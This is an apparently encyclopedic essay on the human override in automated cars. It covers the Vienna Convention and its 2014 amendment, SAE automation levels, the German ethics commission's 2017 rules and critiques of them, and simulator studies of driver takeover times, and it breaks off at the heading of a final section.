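# Ethical guidelines for automated driving and the human override: origins and critiques

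## Driver control and the levels of automation, 1968–2016

A human override in an automated car lets a person take control from the driving system or cancel what it is doing. Since 2017, several European ethics guidelines for automated driving have called for one, and some extend this, with conditions, to cars that need no driver. The idea is older than the guidelines, because traffic law in most of Europe had for decades been based on the assumption that a person drives every vehicle and keeps it under control. When the guidelines appeared, lawyers and engineers were still working out how much of that assumption could hold for cars that steer themselves.

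The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), usually called the Vienna Convention, assumes that a person controls the vehicle. Article 8(1) reads: "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." Under Article 8(5), the driver must "at all times be able to control his vehicle" or to guide his animals. Article 13(1), on speed and distance, goes a little further. The driver must "in all circumstances have his vehicle under control", so as to take proper care and be ready for any manoeuvre the traffic requires. Someone who could take the wheel but is reading a newspaper arguably satisfies Article 8(5), which requires only the ability to control the vehicle, but breaks Article 13(1), which requires actual control. Article 1 defines a driver as a person who drives, which on a plain reading excludes software.

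The treaty binds states rather than motorists, and Article 3 obliges each party to keep its own rules of the road in line with these provisions. It came into force in 1977, and the United Nations' status entry for the *Convention on Road Traffic* lists 91 parties. Most European countries are parties, but the United States, China and Japan are not. Norway joined with a reservation that frees it from Article 8(5), so the duty to be able to control the car did not bind every party.

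### One motorway trip at six levels

When a machine does part of the driving, what "control" can mean depends on which part. Engineers describe how driving is divided between human and machine on a scale from 0 to 5, defined in standard J3016 by SAE International, an American engineering body. The first edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), concentrated on the upper half of the scale and mentioned the lower levels only as points of reference. SAE's second edition (2016) clarified how levels 0 to 2 differ. Germany's federal highway research institute and the American road safety agency NHTSA had published their own scales, but SAE's replaced them, according to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020).

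The scale sorts systems by who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds to events on it, and who acts when the system fails. It also separates systems that work everywhere from those that work only within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the maker designed them for.

A woman drives from her house to an office in the next city, spending an hour of the trip on a motorway. At level 0, she does all the driving and monitoring, and she must deal with any failure. Her car may still brake automatically to avoid a lorry, but this does not raise its level because the scale covers only systems that do part of the driving on a sustained basis, and emergency braking is momentary.

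At level 1 the system either controls speed and distance from the vehicle ahead or keeps the car in its lane. At level 2 it does both. At both levels the driver watches the road and has to act when the system misses something, possibly without warning, because recognising the system's limits is the driver's job.

Level 3 changes the division of work more than any other step. On the motorway, within its design domain, the system now both drives and watches the road, and the driver may look at a film. She remains what *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023), following SAE, calls a "fallback-ready user": when a part fails or the domain is about to end, the system issues a takeover request and she has to resume driving. *BMW's Safety Guidelines for the Testing and Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, by Daman, Götze and other engineers at the carmaker, puts the time she needs on the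 order of seconds. An emergency allows less than that, so the engineers want the system itself to reduce the danger whenever a safe takeover is impossible. They also want it to act if she ignores the request, by slowing down or, where the car can manage it, by changing lanes and pulling over. Both demands go beyond the definition of level 3, which leaves the fallback to her. A level 3 car also needs a hardware architecture in which no single failure becomes dangerous, and Daman and colleagues conclude that better software alone cannot turn a level 2 car into a level 3 car.

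At level 4 she can sleep. The system drives, watches the road and handles its own failures, but only within its domain. If she is still asleep at the exit where the domain ends, the car brings itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state for when a trip cannot continue. At level 5 the domain has no limits, and the system can drive from her house to the office on any road and in any weather that a human driver could manage. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) describes level 5 as decades away and deals mainly with levels 2, 3 and 4.

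### What a level leaves open

The woman's car could operate at several of these levels in one morning. Daman and colleagues give the example of a car with a level 3 function on the motorway and nothing above level 2 in town. The phrase "a level 3 car" is therefore imprecise, because the level describes the function in use, not the car. A driver who loses track of which function is in use may believe the system is monitoring the road when it is not.

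*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), a critique of how American regulators use the scale, points to the clause in J3016 under which levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. Even a high level indicates only what the manufacturer expects of the human, not how well the car drives. SAE's own summary of the standard's first edition, reprinted in *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018), calls the levels descriptive and technical, not normative or legal.

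Level 4 is the widest category. It includes both a family car with a steering wheel and pedals, whose owner can drive whenever she likes, and a robotaxi with neither. Under the definition in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), both are level 4 because no user is expected to respond to a request to intervene. The definition does not specify whether the user must still be able to take control, so the manufacturer can include or omit the steering wheel without changing the level.

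The scale ranks what the human in the seat *has* to do, while an ethical guideline that calls for an override concerns what the human *may* do. The definition of level 4 therefore doesn't settle whether people should be able to overrule a level 4 car. Researchers also criticize the scale for other reasons, chiefly that it takes the engineer's point of view over the user's and that buyers find it unclear. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* makes the second criticism but keeps the levels as one part of its own scheme.

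### Acts that go by the name of override

People use "override" for several different acts, which are easiest to tell apart by who is driving immediately afterward.

Suppose the woman, at level 3, notices a strip of tyre on the road and turns the wheel. This overrides the system, and from then on she is the driver. But a driver can also turn the wheel by accident, and Daman and colleagues describe one who knocks it while reaching for an object. If the system let go then, control would pass to somebody who was neither ready for it nor aware of having it, so they want it to yield only to an explicit intention. They do not claim to know how a car should detect one. The more force or time a system needs before it gives her control, the longer she waits when she does mean to steer. Better sensors may ease this trade-off but probably won't remove it.

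The driver can also switch the system off with a button. The result is the same, but her intention is clearer, though it is perhaps less clear whether her hands are on the wheel. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large use "automated" for vehicles whose driver can disengage the system whenever she thinks it necessary and has the final authority. They use "autonomous" for systems that act independently of her, such as electronic stability control, which corrects a skid by itself in otherwise ordinary cars. The distinction is useful, but it cannot support an argument for overrides, because it makes the conclusion true by definition. SAE's terminology, by contrast, places a robotaxi without a steering wheel among the most automated vehicles on the road.

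With a stop function, the occupant presses a control and the system chooses where and how to stop. The occupant never drives, so she needs no licence, view of the road or steering wheel, and a child or a blind passenger could use the function. But it does not help if the system has failed to detect a tyre in the road, because the same system carries out the stop.

Changing the destination is even further from driving. The driving task, as SAE International (2016) defines it, does not include deciding whether, when and where to travel. A robotaxi passenger who picks a new address changes the trip, but the automated system still makes every decision about lanes and braking. That may be enough for someone who wants an override to protect a person's freedom to go where she likes, but not for someone who wants a human check on dangerous manoeuvres.

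The person who intervenes may also be outside the car. For level 4 vehicles without ordinary controls, Daman and colleagues foresee a human driving remotely through the car's sensors and actuators. Remote assistance is a lighter form, in which staff advise the system or authorise a manoeuvre, such as crossing a solid line to pass a parked van, but do not steer. Both arrangements keep a human in charge, but they give the people on board no more say than bus passengers have.

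A takeover request differs from an override because the system starts it, although both can put the human in control. The system can therefore choose the moment, allow the driver some seconds to respond, and have a manoeuvre ready in case nobody does. In an override, the human chooses the moment, and the system may have had no reason to prepare for a change of driver. Daman and colleagues treat the two under separate guidelines, and UN Regulation 157, the later rulebook for automated lane keeping, also provides for both. Confusing them leads to bad inferences. A study of how quickly people answer a takeover request does not directly measure how well they judge when to interrupt a system that has raised no alarm. Frequent takeover requests also do not in themselves give the driver a right to interrupt the system.

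### The amendment of 2014 and its two routes

By 2013 the old wording was causing problems even for systems well below level 3. In a proposal recorded as *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), OICA, the carmakers' international association, reported doubts about whether modern driver assistance was compatible with the rule that a driver must always be able to control the vehicle. For example, if a car automatically brakes hard for an obstacle when its driver would rather swerve, then on a literal reading of the rule the driver cannot control it for a second or so.

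A working party on road safety at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees the Convention, and governments there did not agree on a remedy. In early March 2014, *Regulatory challenges for the introduction of automated driving* (Pesut, 2014) set out three options: leave Article 8 alone, refer to the technical regulations for vehicles, or add a definition of driver assistance systems. A compromise combining the last two was then being prepared. On 26 March the working party adopted an amendment that Germany, Austria, Belgium, France and Italy had proposed. The official theme was safety, but IOL's *Cars could be driving solo soon* also pointed to a commercial interest, since Germany's premium carmakers depend on being first with sophisticated features.

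A treaty amendment of this kind passes unless enough parties object. The United Nations' *Proposition d'amendements aux articles 8 and 39 de la Convention* (2014) explained that the parties had twelve months from 23 September 2014 to object, and that the amendment would fail at this stage only if a third of them rejected it or called for a conference. Too few did, and the amendment came into force six months after the deadline, on 23 March 2016.

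The new paragraph, Article 8(5bis), sets out when vehicle systems that influence the way a vehicle is driven count as compatible with Articles 8(5) and 13(1). According to UNECE's announcement, reprinted by International Diplomat as *UNECE paves the way for automated driving by updating UN international convention*, a system qualifies if it conforms to the UN vehicle regulations or if the driver can override it or switch it off.

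Under the amendment, a system could satisfy the two articles either by meeting the UN regulations, whether or not the driver could overrule it, or by having an override or an off switch, even if no UN regulation covered it. The amendment did not help systems that had neither. International law after 2016 therefore did not require an override in every automated car, since the drafters were willing to accept technical approval in its place. Any requirement to fit one had to come from somewhere else, such as the technical regulations themselves or national law.

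In practice, the override initially mattered more than this logic suggests. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, still confined automatic steering to speeds below 10 km/h when the amendment took effect, so a system that steered by itself at motorway speed could not qualify through technical conformity. UNECE's experts were working to remove the limit and hoped the change would be adopted in 2017. The self-steering systems they were considering, including lane keeping, self-parking and "highway autopilots", were to work under the driver's permanent supervision. That would rule out watching a film at the wheel, and the Convention still required drivers to minimise any activity other than driving.

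The amendment also left in place Article 8(1)'s requirement that a vehicle have a driver, so a car with nobody at the wheel did not comply, even if it met the technical rules, until states added Article 34bis. The override in Article 8(5bis) must be available to the driver, so a passenger's stop button would not satisfy it. The override lets the driver fulfil a duty of control that exists for the safety of everyone on the road, and the treaty does not present it as a freedom of the people in the car.

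## The German ethics commission on overruling the car, 2017

The Vienna Convention accepts an override because it helps drivers fulfil their duty to keep the car under control. In 2017 a German commission gave a different reason for letting people overrule the car, which was that a free person may decline to let a machine drive. Alexander Dobrindt, then the federal transport minister, had appointed the commission in 2016 to write ethical guidelines for automated and connected driving ("connected" cars exchange data with each other or the road network). The commission's report (Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, 2017) is about thirty pages long and lists 20 rules, then discusses the reasons for them and the points the members had not settled.

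Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the 14-member commission. More than half the members were professors in fields such as law, philosophy and technology assessment. The others included a Daimler board member, Volkswagen's head of research and development, the president of the motoring club ADAC, the chairman of the federation of consumer organisations and a Catholic auxiliary bishop. Judging by their listed offices, no member represented pedestrians or cyclists, and the main objection to the commission's view of freedom concerns people outside the car.

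The commission's members met five times in Berlin, tried out experimental cars from several manufacturers and heard outside experts in January 2017. Five working groups divided up the subject. Armin Grunwald, who heads an institute for technology assessment in Karlsruhe, led the group on human-machine interaction. The expert who spoke on that topic in January came from the German carmakers' association. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the report on 20 June 2017. One member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, wrote that September in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (Luetge 2017) that he knew of few if any broad ethics codes that independent experts had written ahead of regulation.

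### The rules on control

Several of the 20 rules are relevant to who controls the car. Under rule 1, technical development must follow the principle of personal autonomy, defined as freedom of action for which people are themselves responsible. Rule 4 requires lawmakers to balance the greatest possible freedom of choice against the freedom and safety of others. The commission's later discussion focuses on freedom of choice, so readers can easily forget that rule 4 also protects other people.

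Under rule 2, the state may license automated cars only if they can be expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission calls a positive balance of risks. If the cars meet this condition, rule 3 says that residual risks engineers cannot avoid are no reason to keep them off the road. The German engineering academy acatech, whose president sat on the commission, paraphrased the condition more strictly in *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017), writing that the systems have to be "consistently safer" than human drivers. The commission itself wrote "statistically safer" and left open how much safer society should want the systems to be.

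This condition compares automated driving as a whole with human driving, so it doesn't determine whether an automated car should have an override. In an invented example, human drivers cause 100 serious injuries over some distance, an automated car without an override causes 60, and the same car with an override causes 70 because some drivers grab the wheel at the wrong moment. Both versions have a positive balance, so the state could license either. Rule 2 also names the complete prevention of harm as the objective, which favours the version with 60 but doesn't require it. If overrides prevented more crashes than they caused, the preference would reverse.

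Under Rule 6, introducing more highly automated systems, especially ones that prevent collisions, may be an ethical requirement if they can limit damage. But a legal duty to use fully automated transport is "ethically questionable" if it makes people submit to technological imperatives, and the commission adds that nobody may degrade a person to a mere element in a network. The commission has the same doubt about systems that people are not legally required to use but cannot practically avoid.

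Rule 16 requires that people can tell whether a driverless system is in use or whether a driver remains accountable and can overrule the system. The car must make clear at any time who is responsible for control, a stored record must show how responsibility was divided, and countries must standardise the handover. The commission assumes that an accountable driver can overrule the system, but the rule does not require an override in driverless vehicles. A robotaxi without a steering wheel satisfies it, provided nobody could mistake the robotaxi for a car with a responsible driver. The explicit duty to fit an override where there is a driver came from the German Road Traffic Act, which parliament amended the same year.

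Rules 17 and 19 deal with emergencies. Under rule 17, designers must make an abrupt handover to the driver virtually unnecessary and adapt the system to the way people communicate, not the reverse. Under rule 19, the car must reach a "safe condition", the commission's term for a minimal risk condition, without human help in an emergency. Neither rule gives the human a role in an emergency or forbids her to intervene.

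### The argument from freedom

The commission takes up overruling directly in section 3 of its discussion. It asks how far a driver's voluntary return to the controls should be ruled out, and whether a driver has an ethical duty not to drive if that would make the roads safer. It also asks the opposite, whether ultimate responsibility should stay with the human until accidents are certain not to happen. (The English text is loose about which cars it means: it speaks of "conditionally automated" driving, the usual name for level 3, and in the same sentence of a "highly automated mode", the usual name for level 4.)

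The commission's argument is about what a state may do to its citizens, and it does not directly answer these questions. The commission holds that autonomous people can make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving aggressively or exceeding the advisory speed limit. A state that tried to engineer such behaviour out of large areas of life, supposedly for the citizens' own good, would not be treating them as politically mature. Even when well meant, an absolute commitment to safety can undermine a liberal society. The commission has a similar worry about schemes that only appear voluntary, such as "pay as you drive" insurance. It wants safety and freedom to be weighed on the basis of democracy and fundamental rights, and concludes: "There is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom."

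This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it rules out only the view that safety always takes priority over freedom. It does not establish that freedom takes priority in every case, or in this one. A parliament could weigh the two and bar drivers from retaking control in certain situations without contradicting it.

On stretches of the Autobahn with only an advisory speed limit, for example, a driver may lawfully exceed it. But the driver can still be liable for a crash if excessive speed was a major factor, as Müller and Gogoll (2020) point out in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*. That fits rule 1, in which people answer for what they freely do, but it does little to help anyone the driver hits.

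Section 4 covers cars in which the driver and the system share the driving. The commission takes the driver's ability to override as a fact and infers that the interface must show at every moment who is driving. The system may hand over when it can no longer guarantee safe driving, but it has to allow a transition period, since a driver who might get the car back at any instant gains nothing from the automation. If there is no time for a handover, the car must keep control while it moves to a minimal risk condition, provided that is safest for the occupants and everyone else involved.

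It is unclear whether section 4 covers a driver who is watching a film on the motorway, looks up as her car begins an emergency stop, and wrenches the wheel. The passage is about a system with no time to call on the driver. On a narrow reading, it only forbids the car from handing the emergency over to her. On a wider reading, the car must keep control even against her will, and letting her take over would break the requirement. The wider reading would mean that the commission itself accepted a safety limit on overruling the car. The members may not have considered a sudden grab for the wheel.

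In section 5 the commission asks whether the law should make automated systems compulsory once they drive better than people. It argues that freedom of action includes the freedom not to use a technical possibility, and that compulsion would severely limit people's opportunities for development, including the enjoyment of driving. It concludes that a general gain in safety cannot *by itself* justify making autonomous systems mandatory. This leaves room for a mandate with further grounds, which the commission does not specify. It is firmer about a network that would control all traffic centrally and track every road user, saying that the gain in convenience and safety could not justify the loss of freedom.

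Section 6 concerns machines that give orders. The commission does not object to a level 2 car that warns a tired driver, because she can ignore the warning. It is more critical of a car that refuses to start until she has taken her break, which it compares to a care robot that forces patients to take their medicine instead of laying it out for them. It holds that people must keep the right to decide for themselves whether to rest or take medicine. The commission is not quite consistent, though, because it first suggests that binding commands might be a matter for the legislature to weigh and ends by calling them incompatible with the concept of an autonomous human being.

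In Section 7, the commission warns that if automation takes over for long enough, people may irreversibly lose skills that need regular practice, such as driving and surgery. It cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article on automation, but proposes no remedy in the section, such as compulsory practice. The concern is a reason to let people go on driving, since otherwise they will forget how. It is also a reason to doubt an override that drivers use once a year, because the right to take the wheel is of little use to someone who can no longer drive well.

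Lütge went further than the report in an interview, the Technical University of Munich's *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*. Engineers had told the commission that driving becomes less safe when humans intervene. Lütge did not dispute this, but said that people have a basic right not to have to submit to technology, and so "it must be possible to deactivate automated control." The report contains no such general requirement. His account shows that the members had heard the safety objection and that at least one of them upheld the right anyway. If the right rests on freedom alone, as it does for Lütge here, evidence that interventions cause crashes shows that upholding it makes driving less safe, but does not refute it.

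### The objection that driving endangers others

The commission's examples do not distinguish between two kinds of unreasonable choice. A patient who refuses her medicine mostly harms herself, but a tired or aggressive driver can kill a cyclist. A law against such driving need not be paternalistic, because its purpose can be to protect the cyclist rather than improve the driver. The commission's objection to a state that acts for the citizen's supposed good does not apply to that kind of law, and rule 4 already includes the safety of others in the balance.

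A month before the commission reported, the philosophers Sparrow and Howard (2017) argued in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that human driving should be illegal once cars drive more safely by themselves than with a human at the controls. They grant that people arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but think the right to impose risk on others without their consent is much weaker. The public tolerates the danger from cars because travel has seemed to require it, but does not tolerate the unnecessary danger added by drunk driving. Once cars are safer by themselves, anyone who takes the wheel becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because they too add unnecessary danger.

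Sparrow and Howard's argument starts from almost the same condition as rule 2. They think it unethical to sell driverless cars until the cars are safer than human drivers, and the commission would not license them before then either. But once cars meet this condition, Sparrow and Howard's argument uses their safety as a premise for banning human drivers. The two conditions differ because rule 2 covers all harm, while Sparrow and Howard consider only the risk to third parties. A car could achieve a positive balance under rule 2 by protecting its occupants better without being any safer for pedestrians, and their argument would not yet apply.

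Sparrow and Howard expect pressure for a ban on manual driving to come through the courts. Someone injured by a driver could sue her for negligence because she took over from a safer system. The victim could also sue the manufacturer for offering manual control, because the resulting casualties were foreseeable. Insurance and hire charges would add to the pressure. They do not expect an overnight ban, since the average car was then almost ten years old in the European Union and over eleven in the United States. They think lawmakers are more likely to require that new cars have no manual option, or to forbid people to drive self-driving cars by hand on public roads.

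Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, consider only level 5 cars and assume that these are as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, serve people's purposes as well and put others at less risk. Their principle is that if two means to an end are equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly, a person must not choose the one that imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on others. They count even 5 or 10 per cent more risk across a large population as significant. They think a slightly stronger version of the principle, which requires people to bear a modest extra cost, best explains why drunk driving is wrong.

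The commission had counted the enjoyment of driving among the things a mandate would take away. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss. Drinkers also lose a pleasure when they have to stay sober for the drive home, and nobody accepts that as an excuse for drunk driving. People who enjoy driving could still do it on a race track or a private road. The argument does allow someone who already owns an ordinary car to keep driving it for as long as switching would cost her more than a modest amount of money.

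Bhargava and Berkey also compare a ban on selling new ordinary cars to compulsory vaccination. Both work best when nearly everyone takes part, in the case of cars because automated ones can coordinate with one another. They quote estimates, taken from the European Commission, that automated cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10 per cent of vehicles and 21,700 if they made up 90 per cent, so nine times as many automated cars would save almost twenty times as many lives. They add that the ban, unlike a vaccine mandate, does not have to overcome the objection from bodily autonomy.

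The German commission had itself used the vaccination analogy, but for a different purpose. It argued that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable if it lowered the risk for every road user equally, much as compulsory vaccination lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who will suffer a side effect. It did not ask whether the same reasoning would support compulsory automation, though it probably should have, because the arguments are similar in structure. The commission could still reply that a rule for programming constrains manufacturers, while compulsory automation constrains everyone who wants to drive.

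### Replies on behalf of the driver

Perhaps the most natural reply is that the extra risk from one careful driver is too small to wrong anybody. We let people jog on the pavement although they might knock someone over. We also let them drive for pleasure, which adds more risk to others over staying at home than driving to work adds over riding there in an automated car. If the pleasure drive is permissible, driving to work should be too. The logic is good, but opponents can reject the premise, as Bhargava and Berkey do. They accept that driving on public roads merely for pleasure is often wrong already. Müller and Gogoll also deny that the risk of ordinary traffic is negligible, and think that people accept such risks only in return for some compensation. In their view, morality requires a ban on manual cars in regular traffic once autonomous cars are significantly safer, though they also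 look for a way to accommodate people who enjoy driving.

A careful driver can object to being compared with the average driver. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small group of young or reckless drivers causes most fatal crashes, so a system could be safer than the average driver but less safe than most drivers. For someone concerned only with total harm, being safer than average is enough. A more Kantian view, which forbids trading one person's safety for another's benefit, might require the system to be safer than most drivers or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close this gap quickly, and think governments should consider total harm in any case. If progress is slower than they expect, a good driver could for some years endanger people less than the system would.

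A *right* to drive is harder to establish. The Drive's *This Is the Human Driving Manifesto* calls for a constitutional amendment to create one, within the limits of safety technologies that do not infringe freedom of movement. Kranak (2020), in *Will Autonomous Vehicles Eliminate a Right to Drive?*, tries to derive the right from less controversial ones, such as freedom of movement, and reports that the attempt fails. One difficulty is that a self-driving car can take its owner to the same places. Kranak finds better support in the consequences, once paternalism and harm to others are both considered. However, a right based on consequences weakens as automated cars improve.

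Every society has to choose how much risk to accept for how much freedom, and the commission's best reply is that section 3 leaves this choice to democratic weighing. Sparrow and Howard themselves concede that the law tolerates far more risk on the roads than it has to, since a lower speed limit would save lives. They suggest that the public will be less forgiving towards people who refuse automation, because automation frees drivers from a chore while a speed limiter only restricts them, but this prediction could be wrong. The argument from freedom therefore holds up reasonably well against the objection. It gives drivers no veto over a ban, but supporters of a ban would have to win a political argument about what people would lose, as well as show that casualties would fall.

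### Driving by hand and intervening

Most of this debate is about manual driving, where a person chooses to drive a whole trip or part of it. Taking over from the system in the middle of a manoeuvre is a different act, and a law could permit either one and forbid the other. A ban on manual driving could exempt emergencies. A car could let its owner drive whenever she liked but make her wait for it to finish a lane change before taking over.

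The risk of overriding the car also differs from the risk of driving manually. Comparing manual with automated driving requires crash rates over many kilometres, but those rates are a poor guide to how well someone will act when she has just looked up from a film and has two seconds to respond. She may do far worse than an ordinary driver because she does not know what is behind her, or she may have noticed a strip of tyre that the sensors missed. Even if Sparrow and Howard are right that people drive more dangerously than machines, it does not follow that every override increases the danger.

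The literature on bans mostly does not address this question. Müller and Gogoll mention in a note that one can debate whether humans should always be able to trigger an emergency mode that gives them control, but they treat the question as irrelevant to their argument. Bhargava and Berkey want manufacturers to leave out a manual mode that people would use for pleasure. They would allow a manual override where the car detects that it is off-road, on a race track or on a construction site. Because this permission depends on location, it would not help the woman on the motorway. The product liability argument in Sparrow and Howard is broader and applies to any manufacturer that offers optional human control. If courts accepted it, drivers would lose the steering wheel for emergencies as well as for pleasure.

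Arguments for a right to drive do not easily extend to intervention either. Someone who distrusts the system or enjoys driving can switch it off before she leaves, or ask for control and wait ten seconds for a calm moment. Either option lets her exercise the freedom not to use a technology, which section 5 defends, and satisfies Lütge's demand that people be able to deactivate the system. Neither that freedom nor Lütge's demand requires the car to give up control in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre.

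The commission had one reason of principle that might justify an override even in the last second or so before a crash. It describes a driver on a hillside road who comes upon children playing and can either risk hitting them or drive over the edge. In a highly automated car, a programmer has made that choice in advance instead of the driver, and the commission saw this as a threat to moral self-determination. An override could return the decision to the driver only if it worked in that last second, when section 4 leaves control with the car. The members never proposed such an override as a solution. Lütge, discussing a similar case in the Technical University of Munich interview, said that the car should brake as effectively as possible.

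A car could therefore comply with the German rules if it gave its driver control on request in ordinary traffic but kept control during an emergency stop. A driver who insists on being able to interrupt the car even then usually does so for safety, because she thinks the car is about to do something dangerous. That is a good reason only if drivers in her position tend to be right and can act in time.

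## Evidence on people taking control from automated cars, 1983–2026

Researchers have timed drivers taking over from automated cars in well over a hundred experiments, nearly all of them in simulators. In most of these, the car asked the driver to take over, so the experiments provide a good deal of evidence about how people drive in the first seconds after taking over, but very little about whether they choose the right moments to interrupt the automation.

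### The tasks that automation leaves behind

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem decades before anyone sold an automated car, in a discussion of industrial process control with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argued that designers who think the operator is unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. These are often the hardest tasks, and the operator no longer gets practice from doing the routine ones.

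An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting quickly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may perform like a beginner when taking over. By then something has usually gone wrong, and controlling the plant requires more skill than usual.

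The operator also lacks current knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once has very little information to go on, and a driver who looks up from a film is in much the same position.

Watching the system the whole time would help, but people are bad at it. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She also points out that designers automate a decision because the computer makes it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check it. Better concentration would not solve this problem, because he cannot follow the calculation in real time and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. This is probably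 the paper's most important point for overrides. If a car passes a lorry more closely than its driver would, she can't tell from her seat whether the system has made a mistake or has measured the gap better than she has.

Bainbridge's remedies depend on how fast a failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the machine should do it automatically. If a failure unfolds within seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. Where no reliable automatic response exists and the consequences would be unacceptable, she thinks nobody should build the process. For slower failures, operators can keep their skills by controlling the process by hand for part of every shift or by practicing on a simulator. Operators of the most successful systems may need the most training because they so rarely have to intervene, but people who buy cars normally get no such training.

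She also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The drivers in the experiments below learned on ordinary cars, so they may have performed better than a generation that has rarely driven would.

### Taking over when the car asks

In a typical experiment, a distracted driver in a simulator gets a few seconds' warning of an obstacle. For *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) had 32 BMW employees ride along a three-lane motorway at 120 km/h while doing a visually demanding task on a screen. The experimenters told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it signalled them to take over. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside to reveal a crash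 in their lane, and at the same instant a tone and an icon signalled them to take over.

Half the drivers had five seconds (167 metres at that speed) before they would hit the wreck, and half had seven (233 metres). The middle lane was free. A separate group drove the same route by hand, without any warning sound.

Drivers given five seconds' warning first braked after an average of 2.1 seconds and first steered after 2.3. Those given seven seconds took longer, 3.1 and 3.7 seconds, but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Reaction speed is therefore a poor measure of how well a driver takes over. Drivers taking over from automation braked and swerved much harder than those who had been driving all along, with average peak accelerations of 6.8 against 2.9 metres per second squared in the five-second groups and 5.7 against 1.8 in the seven-second groups. Two drivers with the shorter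 warning swerved onto the hard shoulder although the middle lane was empty.

Only a minority of the drivers who changed lane looked over their shoulder first. Gold and colleagues had left the blind spot empty, but they point out that a vehicle there could have led to a collision in either group. The groups were small, with only five manual drivers in the five-second comparison, and the difference in acceleration between the two warning times was not statistically significant. The study is therefore weaker evidence that seven seconds' warning is safer than five than it is that automation makes the first manoeuvre rougher.

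Drivers also need time to return to normal driving after they first touch the brake. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) analysed 37 experienced drivers in a simulator at the University of Leeds, at a target speed of 70 mph (113 km/h). The automation switched itself off every six minutes on one drive, and on another when the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds. In both cases drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane, during which it would travel more than a kilometre at that speed. Wandering slightly within a lane is seldom dangerous on an empty road, but it matters more if the driver has just swerved around something and has traffic on both sides.

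After the first ten seconds or so of manual driving, the drivers steered more steadily when the automation had switched off at regular intervals. This may count in favour of overrides, since a driver who decides to take control knows that she is about to have it. But the regular schedule gave drivers minutes to prepare, whereas a driver who sees a strip of tyre on the road has perhaps two seconds.

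### The slow drivers behind the average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined results from 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Averaged over 520 experimental conditions, drivers took 2.72 seconds to first intervene after the request or hazard. A car at 110 km/h travels 83 metres in that time.

Takeover time depends on what the driver has been doing and how the car alerts her. Holding a phone or tablet added 1.33 seconds on average, whereas a visual task that left the hands free added only 0.29. A film on the dashboard therefore probably delays a driver less than the same film on a tablet in her hands. People were a full second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that a first emergency in real traffic will go worse than averages that include practised drivers would indicate. People took over about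 1.4 seconds sooner after a sound or vibration than after a visual signal alone, though few studies had compared them.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers no reason to hurry. Zhang and colleagues therefore want researchers to distinguish how fast drivers can take over from how fast they choose to.

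Eriksson and Stanton (2017) removed the time pressure in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or watched the system, and took control when the car prompted them. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the prompts came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds in normal motorway conditions. The fastest driver took 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, as Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports. At the simulator's 70 mph, a car travels 59 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer. Newspaper readers were slower, and their times varied more. The slowest driver might have been quicker in an emergency, but a designer who plans for the average will still leave some people without enough time.

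In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues later made the same complaint about designing for an average driver. They cite evidence that people take a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer to take over without time pressure than in urgent conditions.

The most recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), reaches a similar conclusion from more material. It examined 100 articles and found that takeover times typically had a long tail of slow drivers. Studies in this field commonly use a seven-second warning, during which a car at 110 km/h travels about 214 metres. Some of the reviewed studies found this too short for most drivers in real conditions, while another found it too long at 80 km/h. The recommended warnings ranged from 5 to 15 seconds.

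Liang and colleagues propose replacing the fixed warning with one that the car calculates from the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. In the studies they could use, the takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6, for a total of 8.65 seconds, or 264 metres at 110 km/h. A much longer warning is not necessarily better, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may dismiss an early request as a false alarm.

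None of this helps a driver who takes control on her own initiative, because she has only the time between noticing the danger and the collision.

### Taking over unasked

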